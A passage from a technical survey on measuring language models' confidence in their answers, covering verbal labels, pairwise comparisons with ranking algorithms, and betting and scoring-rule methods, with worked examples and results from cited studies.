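The simplest design gives the model a fixed list of phrases and assigns probabilities to them afterwards. Tian and colleagues asked in one prompt for a best guess and one expression from a list that ran from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They then converted each phrase to a number using a social media survey of 123 people. In such a conversion, "Almost certain" might become 0.95 and "Almost no chance" 0.02.

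They also tried a mapping based on the model's own record. On questions with known answers, they calculated how often the model was right when it used each phrase, and used that share as the phrase's probability on other questions. Phrases the model never used kept their survey values. A phrase it used only once got a value of 0 or 1, depending on whether that answer was right.

Another design shows the model what each phrase means. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the request for a rating lists ten labels with their probability ranges:

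| Label | Range | Label | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance | 0.0–0.1 | Better than even | 0.5–0.6 |
| Really unlikely | 0.1–0.2 | Likely | 0.6–0.7 |
| Chances are slight | 0.2–0.3 | Very good chance | 0.7–0.8 |
| Unlikely | 0.3–0.4 | Highly likely | 0.8–0.9 |
| Less than even | 0.4–0.5 | Almost certain | 0.9–1.0 |

The model replies with the label alone, without reasoning, and the program converts it to the middle of its range, from 0.05 to 0.95.

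The third design lets the model hedge freely in its answer. A second language model can read the reply and estimate how sure it sounds. This works on ordinary prose, but it requires an extra model call, and the score depends on how the second model interprets the words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, avoided the second model. Their prompt asked the answering model to include uncertainty phrases in its reply and list them in a separate field. A program looked up each phrase in a table and averaged the values, because people who hear several such phrases in one statement tend to average them. With "almost certain" at 0.92 and "I think" at 0.63, a reply that used both would score 0.775.

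### How the mapping can hide a ceiling

Suppose a model labels 700 of 1,000 answers "Almost certain" and 86% of those are right. If the designer counts the label as 0.95, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 9 percentage points, and these answers add 0.063 to the ECE. If the designer counts it as 1.00, the gap is 14 points and the answers add 0.098, although the model's replies are the same. If the designer sets the label to 0.86, the gap disappears.

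The ceiling remains with all three values, because the 98 wrong answers among the 700 have the same label as the right ones. A designer should therefore check for a ceiling before mapping the labels to numbers, by counting how many answers have the top label and how many of those are wrong.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so any mapping that keeps the labels distinct and in order leaves it unchanged. A mapping that gives two labels the same value loses information. Suppose the other 300 answers are 200 labeled "Likely", 75% of them right, and 100 labeled "Probably", 50% of them right. If a table maps both phrases to 0.7, the AUROC falls from 0.64 to 0.63. The practical loss is larger. A reviewer with time to check 100 answers would find 50 errors in the "Probably" group, but only about 33 by picking at random from the merged group.

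Mappings fitted to accuracy can lose information in this way too. *Causal Evidence* includes a check that uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting values that never decrease from one label to the next. If answers labelled "Very good chance" were less accurate than those labelled "Likely" in the fitting data, the method would give both labels the same value. This guards against random reversals but creates ties, so it's worth storing the original label as well.

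### Early comparisons with numbers

Tian and colleagues compared phrases with probabilities from 0.0 to 1.0 in five models: ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude, and Llama 2. They used trivia questions, TruthfulQA, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. With the survey mapping, phrases had a lower ECE than probabilities in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, so neither format was clearly better calibrated.

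The measure of discrimination was the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers kept. Numbers gave a larger area than phrases in 11 of the 15 combinations, though often only slightly. For GPT-4 on SciQ, the areas were 0.843 for numbers and 0.835 for phrases. The area also depends on how many answers are right, and the model answered the questions again under each prompt, so small differences may not reflect the ratings at all.

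Refitting the phrases to accuracy improved calibration a lot. The ECE fell in 13 of the 15 combinations, and for GPT-4 on SciQ it fell from 0.148 to 0.028. But the area under the curve also fell in 13 of the 15, usually slightly, which could happen if chance results for rare phrases changed the order of the phrases.

A developer can also use past accuracy to correct numbers, so the gain in calibration isn't specific to words. The gain also didn't require a separate value for each phrase. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the ratings with a single fitted parameter, brought GPT-4's survey values on SciQ to an ECE of 0.024. Tian and colleagues concluded that models express uncertainty in numbers at least as well as in words.

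### Labels and numbers for the same answers

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026) provides a more recent comparison. Four models without step-by-step reasoning rated the same answers twice, in separate calls, once with the ten labels and once with a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that the researcher converted to a four-option format.

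| Model and test | ECE, numbers | ECE, labels | AUROC, numbers | AUROC, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, SimpleQA | 0.276 | 0.246 | 0.555 | 0.560 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SimpleQA | 0.421 | 0.351 | 0.507 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.217 | 0.244 | 0.606 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3 235B, SimpleQA | 0.176 | 0.268 | 0.629 | 0.557 |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU-Pro | 0.318 | 0.087 | 0.507 | 0.597 |
| Gemma 4 31B, MMLU-Pro | 0.418 | 0.316 | 0.502 | 0.637 |
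| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.504 | 0.408 | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 235B, MMLU-Pro | 0.347 | 0.311 | 0.675 | 0.645 |

Labels had the higher AUROC in five of the eight comparisons and averaged 0.59, against 0.57 for numbers. Both formats discriminated poorly. Labels' advantage came mainly from the two Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, where numbers were no better than chance. For Qwen3, numbers were better on both tests.

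The clearest case of labels reducing a ceiling effect is Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro. Its numeric ratings were almost all 100, while its labels had an AUROC of 0.637. A designer who sees ratings cluster near the maximum like this in a pilot has good reason to try labels.

The two formats' scores rest on partly different answers, though, because some ratings are missing. On MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 gave a valid number for only 307 of 500 answers but a valid label for all 500. Gemma 4 gave 296 valid numbers and 391 valid labels. In another analysis in the study, apparently limited to answers with both ratings, Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.629 with labels and 0.507 with numbers, so the missing ratings probably don't explain the advantage of labels in that case.

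Labels had the lower ECE in six of the eight comparisons, but the mapping from labels to numbers favors them. The top label counts as a confidence of 0.95, while a written 100 counts as 1.00. For an overconfident model that always gives the highest answer, this difference alone can lower the ECE by up to 0.05. In two of the six comparisons, the labels' advantage was smaller than that.

The prompts also differed in how much of the scale they explained. The label prompt listed ten options with their ranges, while the numeric prompt defined only 0, 70 and 100. A scale of ten numbers with descriptions might have worked as well as the labels, but the study did not include one.

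The number and the label given for the same answer agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation between 0.36 and 0.51 in six of the eight comparisons. The correlation was close to zero for the Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 4's ratings were nearly constant and so left little to correlate. Ties lower a rank correlation, but the result still suggests that switching from numbers to labels changes more than how a model expresses a fixed judgment. A threshold set for one format won't work for the other.

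Labels can hit a ceiling too. The study also tested four reasoning models using only labels. One of them, Kimi K2 Think, gave almost all its answers the same label on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, and its labels carried little information about which answers were right.

### Whose meaning the words carry

The survey mapping assumes that a model uses phrases as people do. To test this assumption, Duan and colleagues built a table of the meanings people give to 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They drew on psychological studies from 1967, 1982 and 2009 and on a 2022 review.

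People don't agree on what these words mean either. In the 1982 study, the middle half of the estimates for "likely" ran from 0.55 to 0.85, but the combined table gives only a single value, 0.655. The table also combines studies that used different methods, so "absolutely certain" ends up at 0.92, below "certain" at 0.96. Those two values come largely from different studies, one of which used a seven-point scale.

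A prompt that assigns ranges to words can override their everyday meanings. "Unlikely" stands for 30–40% in the ten-label prompt but about 20% in the human table. A program given the ranges can convert the word correctly, but a user who sees only the word will probably assume a lower probability.

Duan and colleagues used the human table to score the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 on four datasets each. The scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of the eight cases. The exception was GPT-4o on the GSM8K math problems, where the AUROC was 0.41, below the chance level of 0.5, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones.

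### Fitting the meaning to the model

To replace the human values, they developed a method called VOCAL, which learns a value for each phrase from answers with known results. It searches for the values that minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\big[-z_y\log c_y-(1-z_y)\log(1-c_y)\big]+\gamma\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(c_i-c_j)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the value of phrase $i$, $c_y$ is the average value of the phrases in answer $y$, and $z_y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first part penalizes high values on wrong answers and low values on right ones. If every answer contained exactly one phrase, this part alone would set each phrase's value to the fraction of answers containing it that are right, as in Tian and colleagues' second mapping.

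The second part handles rare phrases by pulling the values of similar phrases together. $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of two phrases, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. The default measure of similarity is the overlap in short sequences, presumably of three letters, which captures spelling rather than meaning. "Likely" and "unlikely" share most of their three-letter sequences, so the method pulls their values together even though they are opposites. It doesn't do this for "likely" and "probable", which are synonyms but share no sequences.

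These are some of the values they report for GPT-4o on SciQ, next to the human ones:

| Phrase | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 0.920 | 1.000 |
| sure | 0.830 | 0.839 |
| I think | 0.630 | 0.710 |
| almost certain | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| can | 0.570 | 0.355 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o means something quite different from people by phrases such as "very likely". However, the values in the GPT-4o column are probably not probabilities. The lowest is exactly 0, the highest is exactly 1, and all eleven values in the full list are, to three decimals, multiples of 1/31. Two-decimal values spanning a range of 0.31 would produce this pattern if they were stretched to run from 0 to 1. The paper describes such stretching in its calibration tests.

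If that happened here, the gaps between GPT-4o and people could be much smaller than they look. For example, if "absolutely certain" had been 0.95 before stretching, "very likely" would have been 0.75 and "likely" 0.64, which are close to the human values.

Stretching would not change the order of the phrases, which differs from the human order. "Almost certain" comes below "I think", and "likely" comes below "can". Some of this may be noise, because the fit used only 300 questions from each dataset. "Can" may also not be a hedge, since it often describes an ability.

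Because VOCAL can change the order of phrases, it can also change discrimination. For GPT-4o on GSM8K, the AUROC rose from 0.41 to about 0.6. Reversing the human scores would have given 0.59, so the fit may have done little more than reverse the human order for these problems. In the six cases with exact figures in the paper, the fitted AUROC was between 0.573 and 0.717. VOCAL beat two measures based on the token probabilities of a single answer in five of the six. Duan and colleagues did not compare VOCAL with confidence written as a number, so the results don't show that free hedging is better than a 0–100 scale.

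The fitted values carried over fairly well between models. When the researchers fitted them on one model and tested them on another, the AUROC on SciQ was between 0.60 and 0.72. But fitting needs a good deal of data. In one test, the AUROC was only about 0.52 with 100 training answers and reached 0.60 with 500.

### When labels are worth using

A mapping fitted to accuracy works better when a program uses the score, but it doesn't help a user who reads the phrase itself. If answers that a model calls "almost certain" are right 75% of the time, people will still take the phrase to mean about 92%. In that case, the system should show a phrase that people understand as about 75%, or show the number.

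Labels are most promising for a model whose numeric ratings are nearly all 100, as with Gemma 4, but they can do harm when a model already makes useful distinctions near the top of the scale. The model in the earlier example, which rated its answers 100, 95 or 90, had an AUROC of 0.70. Converting its ratings directly to the ten labels would turn both 100 and 95 into "Almost certain". A 90 lies on the boundary between "Almost certain" and "Highly likely". The AUROC would fall to 0.63 if the 90s became "Highly likely", and to 0.50 if they became "Almost certain" too.

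A designer could avoid some of this loss by splitting the top range into separate labels for 90–95%, 95–99% and above 99%. None of these studies tested such a scale, and a model might just choose the highest label. A pilot can settle this by checking whether accuracy differs between the new labels.

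## Asking for comparisons and bets instead of ratings

Number scales and verbal labels both let a model give every answer the top rating. If the model has to choose which of two answers it is more confident in, it can't put both at the top. Researchers can combine many such choices into a score for each answer, called relative confidence. Bets are instead meant to penalize overconfidence.

Rating answers separately produces many ties. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), models rated a correct answer and a plausible wrong answer to the same question, each on its own. The two answers got the same rating in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher rating in 22%. Forcing the model to choose between the two answers would break the ties, but this helps only if the model picks the correct answer more often than chance.

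### Turning choices into scores

Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, developed the method for whole batches of questions. It has four steps:

1. The model answers every question in the batch.
2. A program pairs each question with *n* others, drawn at random.
3. For each pair, the model sees both questions with its own answers and has to say which one it is more confident it answered correctly.
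4. A ranking algorithm turns all the choices into one score per question.

With 250 questions and an *n* of 15, this takes 3,750 comparisons. Each question appears in about 30 of them, 15 of its own and about 15 as an opponent for other questions.

They tried three ranking algorithms, all of which treat questions as players and choices as match results. Elo, the rating system used in chess, starts every question at 1,000 points and predicts each match from the current scores:

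$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(s_j-s_i)/400}}$$

Points then move from the loser to the winner, and an unexpected win moves more points than an expected one. The formula in the paper's main text swaps the two scores, which would make the weaker question the favorite. The paper's algorithm has them in the right order, as does *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which later used the method on programming questions. TrueSkill extends Elo by also tracking how uncertain each score is.

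The Bradley-Terry model uses a simpler formula:

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

The method finds the set of positive scores that makes all the observed choices most probable. Suppose a model, sampling at random, prefers question A to question B in three of four comparisons and B to C in three of four, but never compares A with C. The first result gives $s_A/(s_A+s_B)=3/4$, so A's score is three times B's. In the same way, B's score is three times C's. If C's score is 1, the scores are 9, 3 and 1, and the formula predicts that the model would prefer A to C in 90% of comparisons.

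Now suppose the model does compare A with C once, and picks C. No set of scores fits all nine choices exactly. The best fit is about 1.40 for A, 1 for B and 0.71 for C, which cuts A's predicted chance against C to 66%. With so few choices, one surprising result can change the scores this much, so the method needs several comparisons per question. A question that won every comparison would have an infinite score, so Shrivastava and colleagues also added a penalty on extreme scores.

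Elo scores depend on the order of the matches, as *Joint Consistency* (2026) points out, whereas Bradley-Terry fits all the choices together. With the default Elo settings in Shrivastava and colleagues' paper, if A beats B and then B beats C, the final scores are 1,200 for A, 1,104 for B and 696 for C. If the matches happen in the opposite order, the scores are 1,304, 896 and 800. In practice, the three ranking algorithms gave nearly the same results.

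### How much comparisons helped

The experiment covered five models and 14 multiple-choice datasets, with 250 questions from each. The baselines were a single direct rating from 0 to 1 and self-consistency, which samples 15 answers with ratings and combines them. The main measure was the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. The table gives averages over the datasets, and all the comparison scores use TrueSkill.

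| Model | Area: direct | Area: self-consistency | Area: comparisons | AUROC: direct | AUROC: self-consistency | AUROC: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.575 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.627 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.698 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
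| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

Comparisons beat direct ratings for every model, by 6.1 points of area under the curve for Llama and 1.1 for Claude. Ties don't explain the gain, because the researchers broke them at random, which favors ratings with many ties more than the stepwise curve does.

The advantage over self-consistency is much less certain. The area also depends on accuracy, which self-consistency can change, so AUROC is a cleaner way to judge the scores. Self-consistency had the higher AUROC for three of the five models. Without Llama, its average was 0.733, against 0.727 for comparisons.

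Llama, which had the largest gain in the study, also had the strangest baseline. Its area for direct ratings on abstract algebra was only 0.378, compared with 0.655 for GPT-4o and 0.802 for Claude. One possible reason is that some of its answers were malformed or empty, which would be easy to spot in a side-by-side comparison. The paper doesn't discuss this.

Comparisons did best on science and mathematics questions. On the three commonsense datasets, self-consistency had a larger area than even the best of the three ranking algorithms in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Perhaps a model can compare the difficulty of two calculations more easily than that of two everyday situations, but the study didn't test this.

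The method needs 5 to 15 extra calls per question. When both methods used the same number of calls, GPT-4o's advantage in area over self-consistency was 0.9 points with 5 calls and 1.8 with either 10 or 15. Llama's advantage kept growing, from 2.2 points with 5 calls to 4.9 with 15. Asking GPT-4o to explain each choice made the calls longer and lowered the result slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%, because its explanations sometimes contained invented evidence that made it confident in both answers.

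Another test checked whether the model was judging its answers or only the difficulty of the questions. When GPT-4o saw the two questions without its answers, the area fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, below the 84.0% for direct ratings. Seeing its answers therefore seems to help the model a good deal. But the prompt also changed, from asking about confidence to asking which question was more difficult, so the missing answers may not account for the whole drop.

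### Newer tests of comparisons

All five of those models date from 2024 or earlier. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested the somewhat newer GPT-4.1-mini with a slightly different method. The model was given two questions, picked the one it was more confident about, and only then answered both. For pairs in which it answered exactly one question correctly, they measured the share in which it had picked that question. This share means the same as an AUROC, so it can be compared with the AUROC of the model's separate ratings.

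| Questions | Separate ratings | Choice between two |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (math) | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Choices did better than ratings on four of the six sets, though the averages are close (0.65 against 0.63). On TruthfulQA, choices were no better than chance. The test was hard for comparisons because the model chose before writing either answer, and its separate choices weren't combined into a score. The gain on GSM8K is still large enough to make comparisons worth trying when a model gives every math answer the same rating.

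Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model on ratings and on choices, and found that training on one didn't improve the other. They conclude that the model uses a separate routine for each, rather than reading both from one internal signal. If so, a good result with one format is weak evidence that the other will work.

*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) found that, in Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, paired choices gave better evidence than ratings from 0 to 10. The models chose between a claim and its negation, and the score used token probabilities. The result therefore supports forced choices in general more than comparisons between different questions.

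### Running the comparisons

Models sometimes make inconsistent choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) shows many such contradictions among the candidate answers to a single trivia question. Ranking algorithms can average out random contradictions, but not a bias that affects all the choices.

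The best-known bias is a preference for whichever option comes first or second. It was small in GPT-4.1-mini, which picked the first question 55% of the time. *Who can we trust?* (2026) recommends correcting for position before fitting a Bradley-Terry model, because position bias violates the model's assumptions. Asking about each pair in both orders is a simple remedy, but it doubles the number of queries. In Shrivastava and colleagues' algorithm, each question comes first in its own *n* matches and second in about as many others, so a constant bias should mostly cancel out.

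The number of comparisons also has a lower limit. If no comparison links one group of questions to the rest, no algorithm can rank the two groups against each other. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which ranks texts by how certain they sound, made such a split unlikely by keeping the number of comparisons per text above the natural logarithm of the number of texts. For 1,000 questions, that means at least seven comparisons per question. The study then used its extra comparisons on texts with neighboring ranks, where the order was least certain, and used a version of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. Allowing ties in a confidence question could bring the ceiling back, since a model might rate most pairs as equal.

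### Ranks within a batch

Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the final scores so that the lowest in the batch becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The scores of 9, 3 and 1 in the example become 1, 0.25 and 0. After the surprising choice, 1.40, 1 and 0.71 become 1, 0.42 and 0, so A and C look as far apart as before. Rescaling the logarithms of the scores instead would turn the first set into 1, 0.5 and 0. In each case, only the order of the rescaled scores is meaningful.

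None of these scores is the probability that an answer is correct. If a model answered all 250 questions correctly, one of those answers would still get a 0. The same answer can also score high in a hard batch and low in an easy one. Bradley-Terry gives the probability that the model prefers one answer to another. A 90% chance that answer A beats answer C doesn't mean that A has a 90% chance of being correct, because both may be wrong.

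A reviewer who can check the 50 least certain answers in each batch needs only a ranking. A system that must show users a percentage has to fit the scores to observed accuracy, using answers with known results that were scored on the same scale as the new ones. Having the model compare each new answer with the same 15 or so reference questions, whose scores stay fixed, would provide that scale. This also suits systems that receive one question at a time and have no batch to rank.

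### When a stake reveals a belief

Suppose a model assigns probability $p$ to its answer being correct and can bet any part of its money at even odds, winning the amount of the stake if the answer is right and losing it otherwise. A stake of $s$ has an expected gain of $ps-(1-p)s=(2p-1)s$, which grows with $s$ whenever $p$ is above 0.5. A model that maximizes only its expected winnings therefore stakes everything whether $p$ is 0.51 or 0.99, so its bets have a ceiling effect too.

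A bettor who maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth behaves differently, because in logarithms losing everything is infinitely bad. If it stakes a fraction $f$ of its money, it maximizes

$$p\ln(1+f)+(1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/(1+f)=(1-p)/(1-f)$, so $f=2p-1$. As *KellyBench* (2026) recounts, John Kelly showed in 1956 that this rule also makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets.

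| Belief that the answer is right | Stake for the highest expected winnings | Stake for the highest expected log wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | everything | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | everything | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | everything | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | everything | 0.98 |

The log-wealth stake goes from its minimum to its maximum as the probability of being correct rises from 0.5 to 1. Below 0.5 the stake is always zero, so it can't distinguish an answer with a 10% chance of being correct from one with a 45% chance unless the bettor can also bet against the answer.

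Inferring a belief from a stake requires knowing what rule the bettor used to set the stake. Real bettors often stake only part of what Kelly's formula recommends, because their probabilities are estimates. The trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) stakes a quarter of the recommended amount. At even odds, a bettor using that rule with a belief of 0.95 would stake 22.5% of their money, and someone who assumed the full formula would infer a belief of 0.61. Staking less is sensible, since *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) calculated full Kelly stakes from models' forecasts and found that many of the models lost everything. A prompt that says only "bet wisely" doesn't specify a rule, so the stakes may still rank answers but can't be converted into probabilities.

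### Scoring rules

A scoring rule avoids stakes and penalizes the stated probability directly. Under the Brier score, a model that believes $p$ and reports $r$ expects a penalty of

$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is smallest when $r=p$. More generally, *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) defines a rule as strictly proper if the true belief is the only report with the best expected score. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scores models' stated confidence with the Brier score for this reason.

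Near the top of the scale, though, even a bettor who cared about the score would have little reason not to round up. A model that is 95% confident and answers 100% adds only $0.05^2=0.0025$ to its expected penalty. A logarithmic score penalizes this much more heavily, because a wrong answer rated 100% incurs an infinite penalty.

Telling a model the scoring rule may also have no effect. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis, with and without telling them they would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, the reported probabilities changed about as much as they did when the same prompt was run twice. They changed substantially more for Llama-4 Scout. The comparison measured only the size of the changes, not whether the probabilities improved.

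### Choosing between the answer and a lottery

Another method offers the model a choice between two ways to win the same prize. It can bet on its answer and win if the answer is right, or it can enter a lottery with a known chance of winning. A model that is 87% confident in its answer should bet on the answer if the lottery has a 75% chance of winning, but take the lottery if the chance is 90%. Because the prize is the same either way, the bettor's attitude to risk doesn't affect the choice, unlike in bets with stakes.

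Each choice can halve the range of possible beliefs. For a belief of 87%, the sequence runs like this:

| Lottery's chance of winning | Choice | Belief must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | answer | 50% and 100% |
| 75% | answer | 75% and 100% |
| 87.5% | lottery | 75% and 87.5% |
| 81.3% | answer | 81.3% and 87.5% |
| 84.4% | answer | 84.4% and 87.5% |
| 85.9% | answer | 85.9% and 87.5% |
| 86.7% | answer | 86.7% and 87.5% |

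Seven choices divide the scale into 128 parts, each less than one percentage point wide. But the search can't correct a mistake, so if the model mistakenly chooses the lottery in the first round, the result can't rise above 50%. A model that habitually backs its own answer would do so every time and end above 99%, so the ceiling effect would remain even with seven questions instead of one. It is safer to ask about a fixed set of lotteries in separate calls and estimate where the model's choices switch.

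Economists and psychologists have studied such methods in people for decades, often with real money. According to Yamin and colleagues, reviews of that research stress that the methods are hard to validate, because nobody can observe a belief directly and asking about it may change it. Researchers therefore often judge a method by how well the reported beliefs predict what people do. This standard suits economists, but a designer who wants to catch wrong answers needs reported confidence that predicts correctness.

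### Odds and decisions in models

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models for fair betting odds on their answers to 187 questions about cause and effect. The prompt said that another person could take either side of the bet, which gives a bettor a reason to be honest. Asking for odds instead of ratings mainly changed which number the models gave most often. GPT-4o offered 1:1 on 55% of the questions, although it got 67% of them right. The models also interpreted "odds" differently. GPT-4-turbo gave 1:1 or lower every time, and Mistral Large 2 nearly always gave odds above 1:1. Only GPT-4o's odds were related to its accuracy, and its ordinary ratings were too. Answers it rated 95 or more were right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest.

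Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran the closest test of lottery-like choices in current models, in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. In each of three areas (kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments), they asked each model about the same 500 cases in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, with instructions that should all lead to the same choice. For example, acting when the probability is above 33% is equivalent to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and to accepting a bet at 2:1.

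They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, which they interpret as the model's belief, could predict all 16 replies. For the most capable models, it largely could. Estimates of that number from some of a model's replies ranked the remaining replies correctly about 80–95% of the time. Stated probabilities were also relatively good measures of it. Weaker models' decisions followed that number only loosely, and the threshold could shift with the wording.

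A bet probably adds little to a strong model's stated probability. With a weaker model, a bet may give a different result, but there is no reason to assume it is a better one. The cases concerned facts about the world, whereas the ceiling is worst when a model judges whether its own answers are correct. A belief can also be consistent and still be wrong.

Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions contained some information that their stated probabilities lacked. They predicted patients' true conditions first from the model's stated probability alone, then from that probability and the model's decision to diagnose or defer. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout and by 5–6% for the other models, though much of the gain for those other models could be chance. Recording a decision along with the rating might help with weaker models.

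### Play money

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) is a small pilot from December 2025 in which three models (Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max) bet a fictional currency on six other models' answers to 100 math and logic questions. The bettors predicted whether each answer was right and staked 1 to 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. They started with a million coins and learned the results after each of four rounds. Each bettor completed three runs, for 5,400 bets in total.

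| Stake in coins | Bets | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only 2 of the 170 largest bets lost, but those bets were 3% of the total. Across all four bands, the AUROC is about 0.62, which is modest.

Changes over the rounds, rather than confidence in particular answers, may explain part of the link between large stakes and high accuracy. The bettors' money grew from 1 million coins to an average of 4.3 million by the start of the last round, so later stakes could be larger. Accuracy also rose, from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last, as the bettors learned which models were weak. Large stakes would therefore go with high accuracy even if each bettor staked the same amount on every answer within a round. This could explain most of the gap between the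 second and third bands, though not the 98.8%.

The bettors also judged other models' answers, not their own. Four of the six models were right at least 90% of the time and the other two less than 40%, so bettors could make many safe bets just by recognizing the strong models. The comparison group made yes-or-no predictions without confidence ratings, so the pilot can't show that stakes work better than ratings. Todasco presents the pilot as a test of the method, not as firm evidence.

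The budget may have been the most useful part of the design. In the first round, a bettor had to spread a million coins over 150 bets, so it couldn't stake the maximum of 100,000 on more than ten. A bettor who maximized expected winnings would put 100,000 coins on each of its ten surest predictions and almost nothing on the rest. So a shared budget forces the model to rank its answers, much as comparisons do.

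Bets can still hit a ceiling when each one has its own budget. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, gave four models up to $100 of virtual money for each of 104 football matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro staked $84 on average. The correlation between a model's stake and its stated confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini, 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and −0.20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

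Claude's negative figure may reflect the betting odds rather than poor self-knowledge. The bets paid at bookmakers' odds, so a bettor should stake most where it thinks the odds are too generous, often on an underdog. Claude tended to bet this way and lost 18% of its stakes. A stake at market odds measures disagreement with the market, so a designer who wants to measure confidence should offer the same odds on every answer.

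### Bets on winning a debate

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, a model privately placed a "bet" from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning, which it was instructed to think of as dollars. Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to about 100.

The two sides' bets added up to far more than 100. The average bet was 73 after the opening speeches and rose to 83 by the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were above 75. When models debated copies of themselves, so that neither side had an advantage, the average still rose from 64 to 75. Telling them that their chance was exactly 50% brought the opening average down to 50, but it rose to 57 by the last speech.

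The paper cites a study of American college debaters, who on average put their chance of winning at 65%. The debaters were almost as overconfident as the models, but their estimates varied much more.

The models had no money at stake in these debates, real or fictional. The prompt set no odds, and a model that lost a bet of 90 didn't have less to bet in the next debate. The bet was in effect a 0–100 rating, and it produced the overconfidence that such ratings usually do. The study had no matching condition that used the word "confidence" instead of "bet", so we can't tell whether the wording changed anything.

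### Whether a bet needs consequences

People treat a bet differently from a rating because they want the money. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues that betting and scoring rules are ineffective with language models because these methods assume preferences that a model may not have. The small effect of announcing a squared-error score fits that view. Smolin and Wilder's results complicate it, since strong models followed stated payoffs quite consistently. But a model follows a payoff rule in a prompt by calculating from a probability, so an inflated probability produces an inflated bet.

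Some models would be certain to lose money if they had to bet according to their confidence ratings. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had models rate all four options of a question, the ratings added up to between 198% and 315% on average for options presented as the models' own answers. If each rating were the price a model would pay for a ticket worth $1 if that option is right, the model would pay about $2 to $3 for all four tickets and get $1 back. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses whatever happens a Dutch book, as *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) explains.

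The loss is much smaller when a model gives numerical forecasts for related events. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) put 14 questions about a stock to GPT-OSS-120B on each of 100 occasions and calculated that a trader could lock in an average profit of 0.2% of the amount staked by betting against its answers. In an ordinary prompt, such a loss has no consequences for the model, which doesn't learn from it.

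Training can supply the missing consequence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for badly stated confidence. With the Brier score, a model that reports its true probability $p$ can expect a reward of

$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

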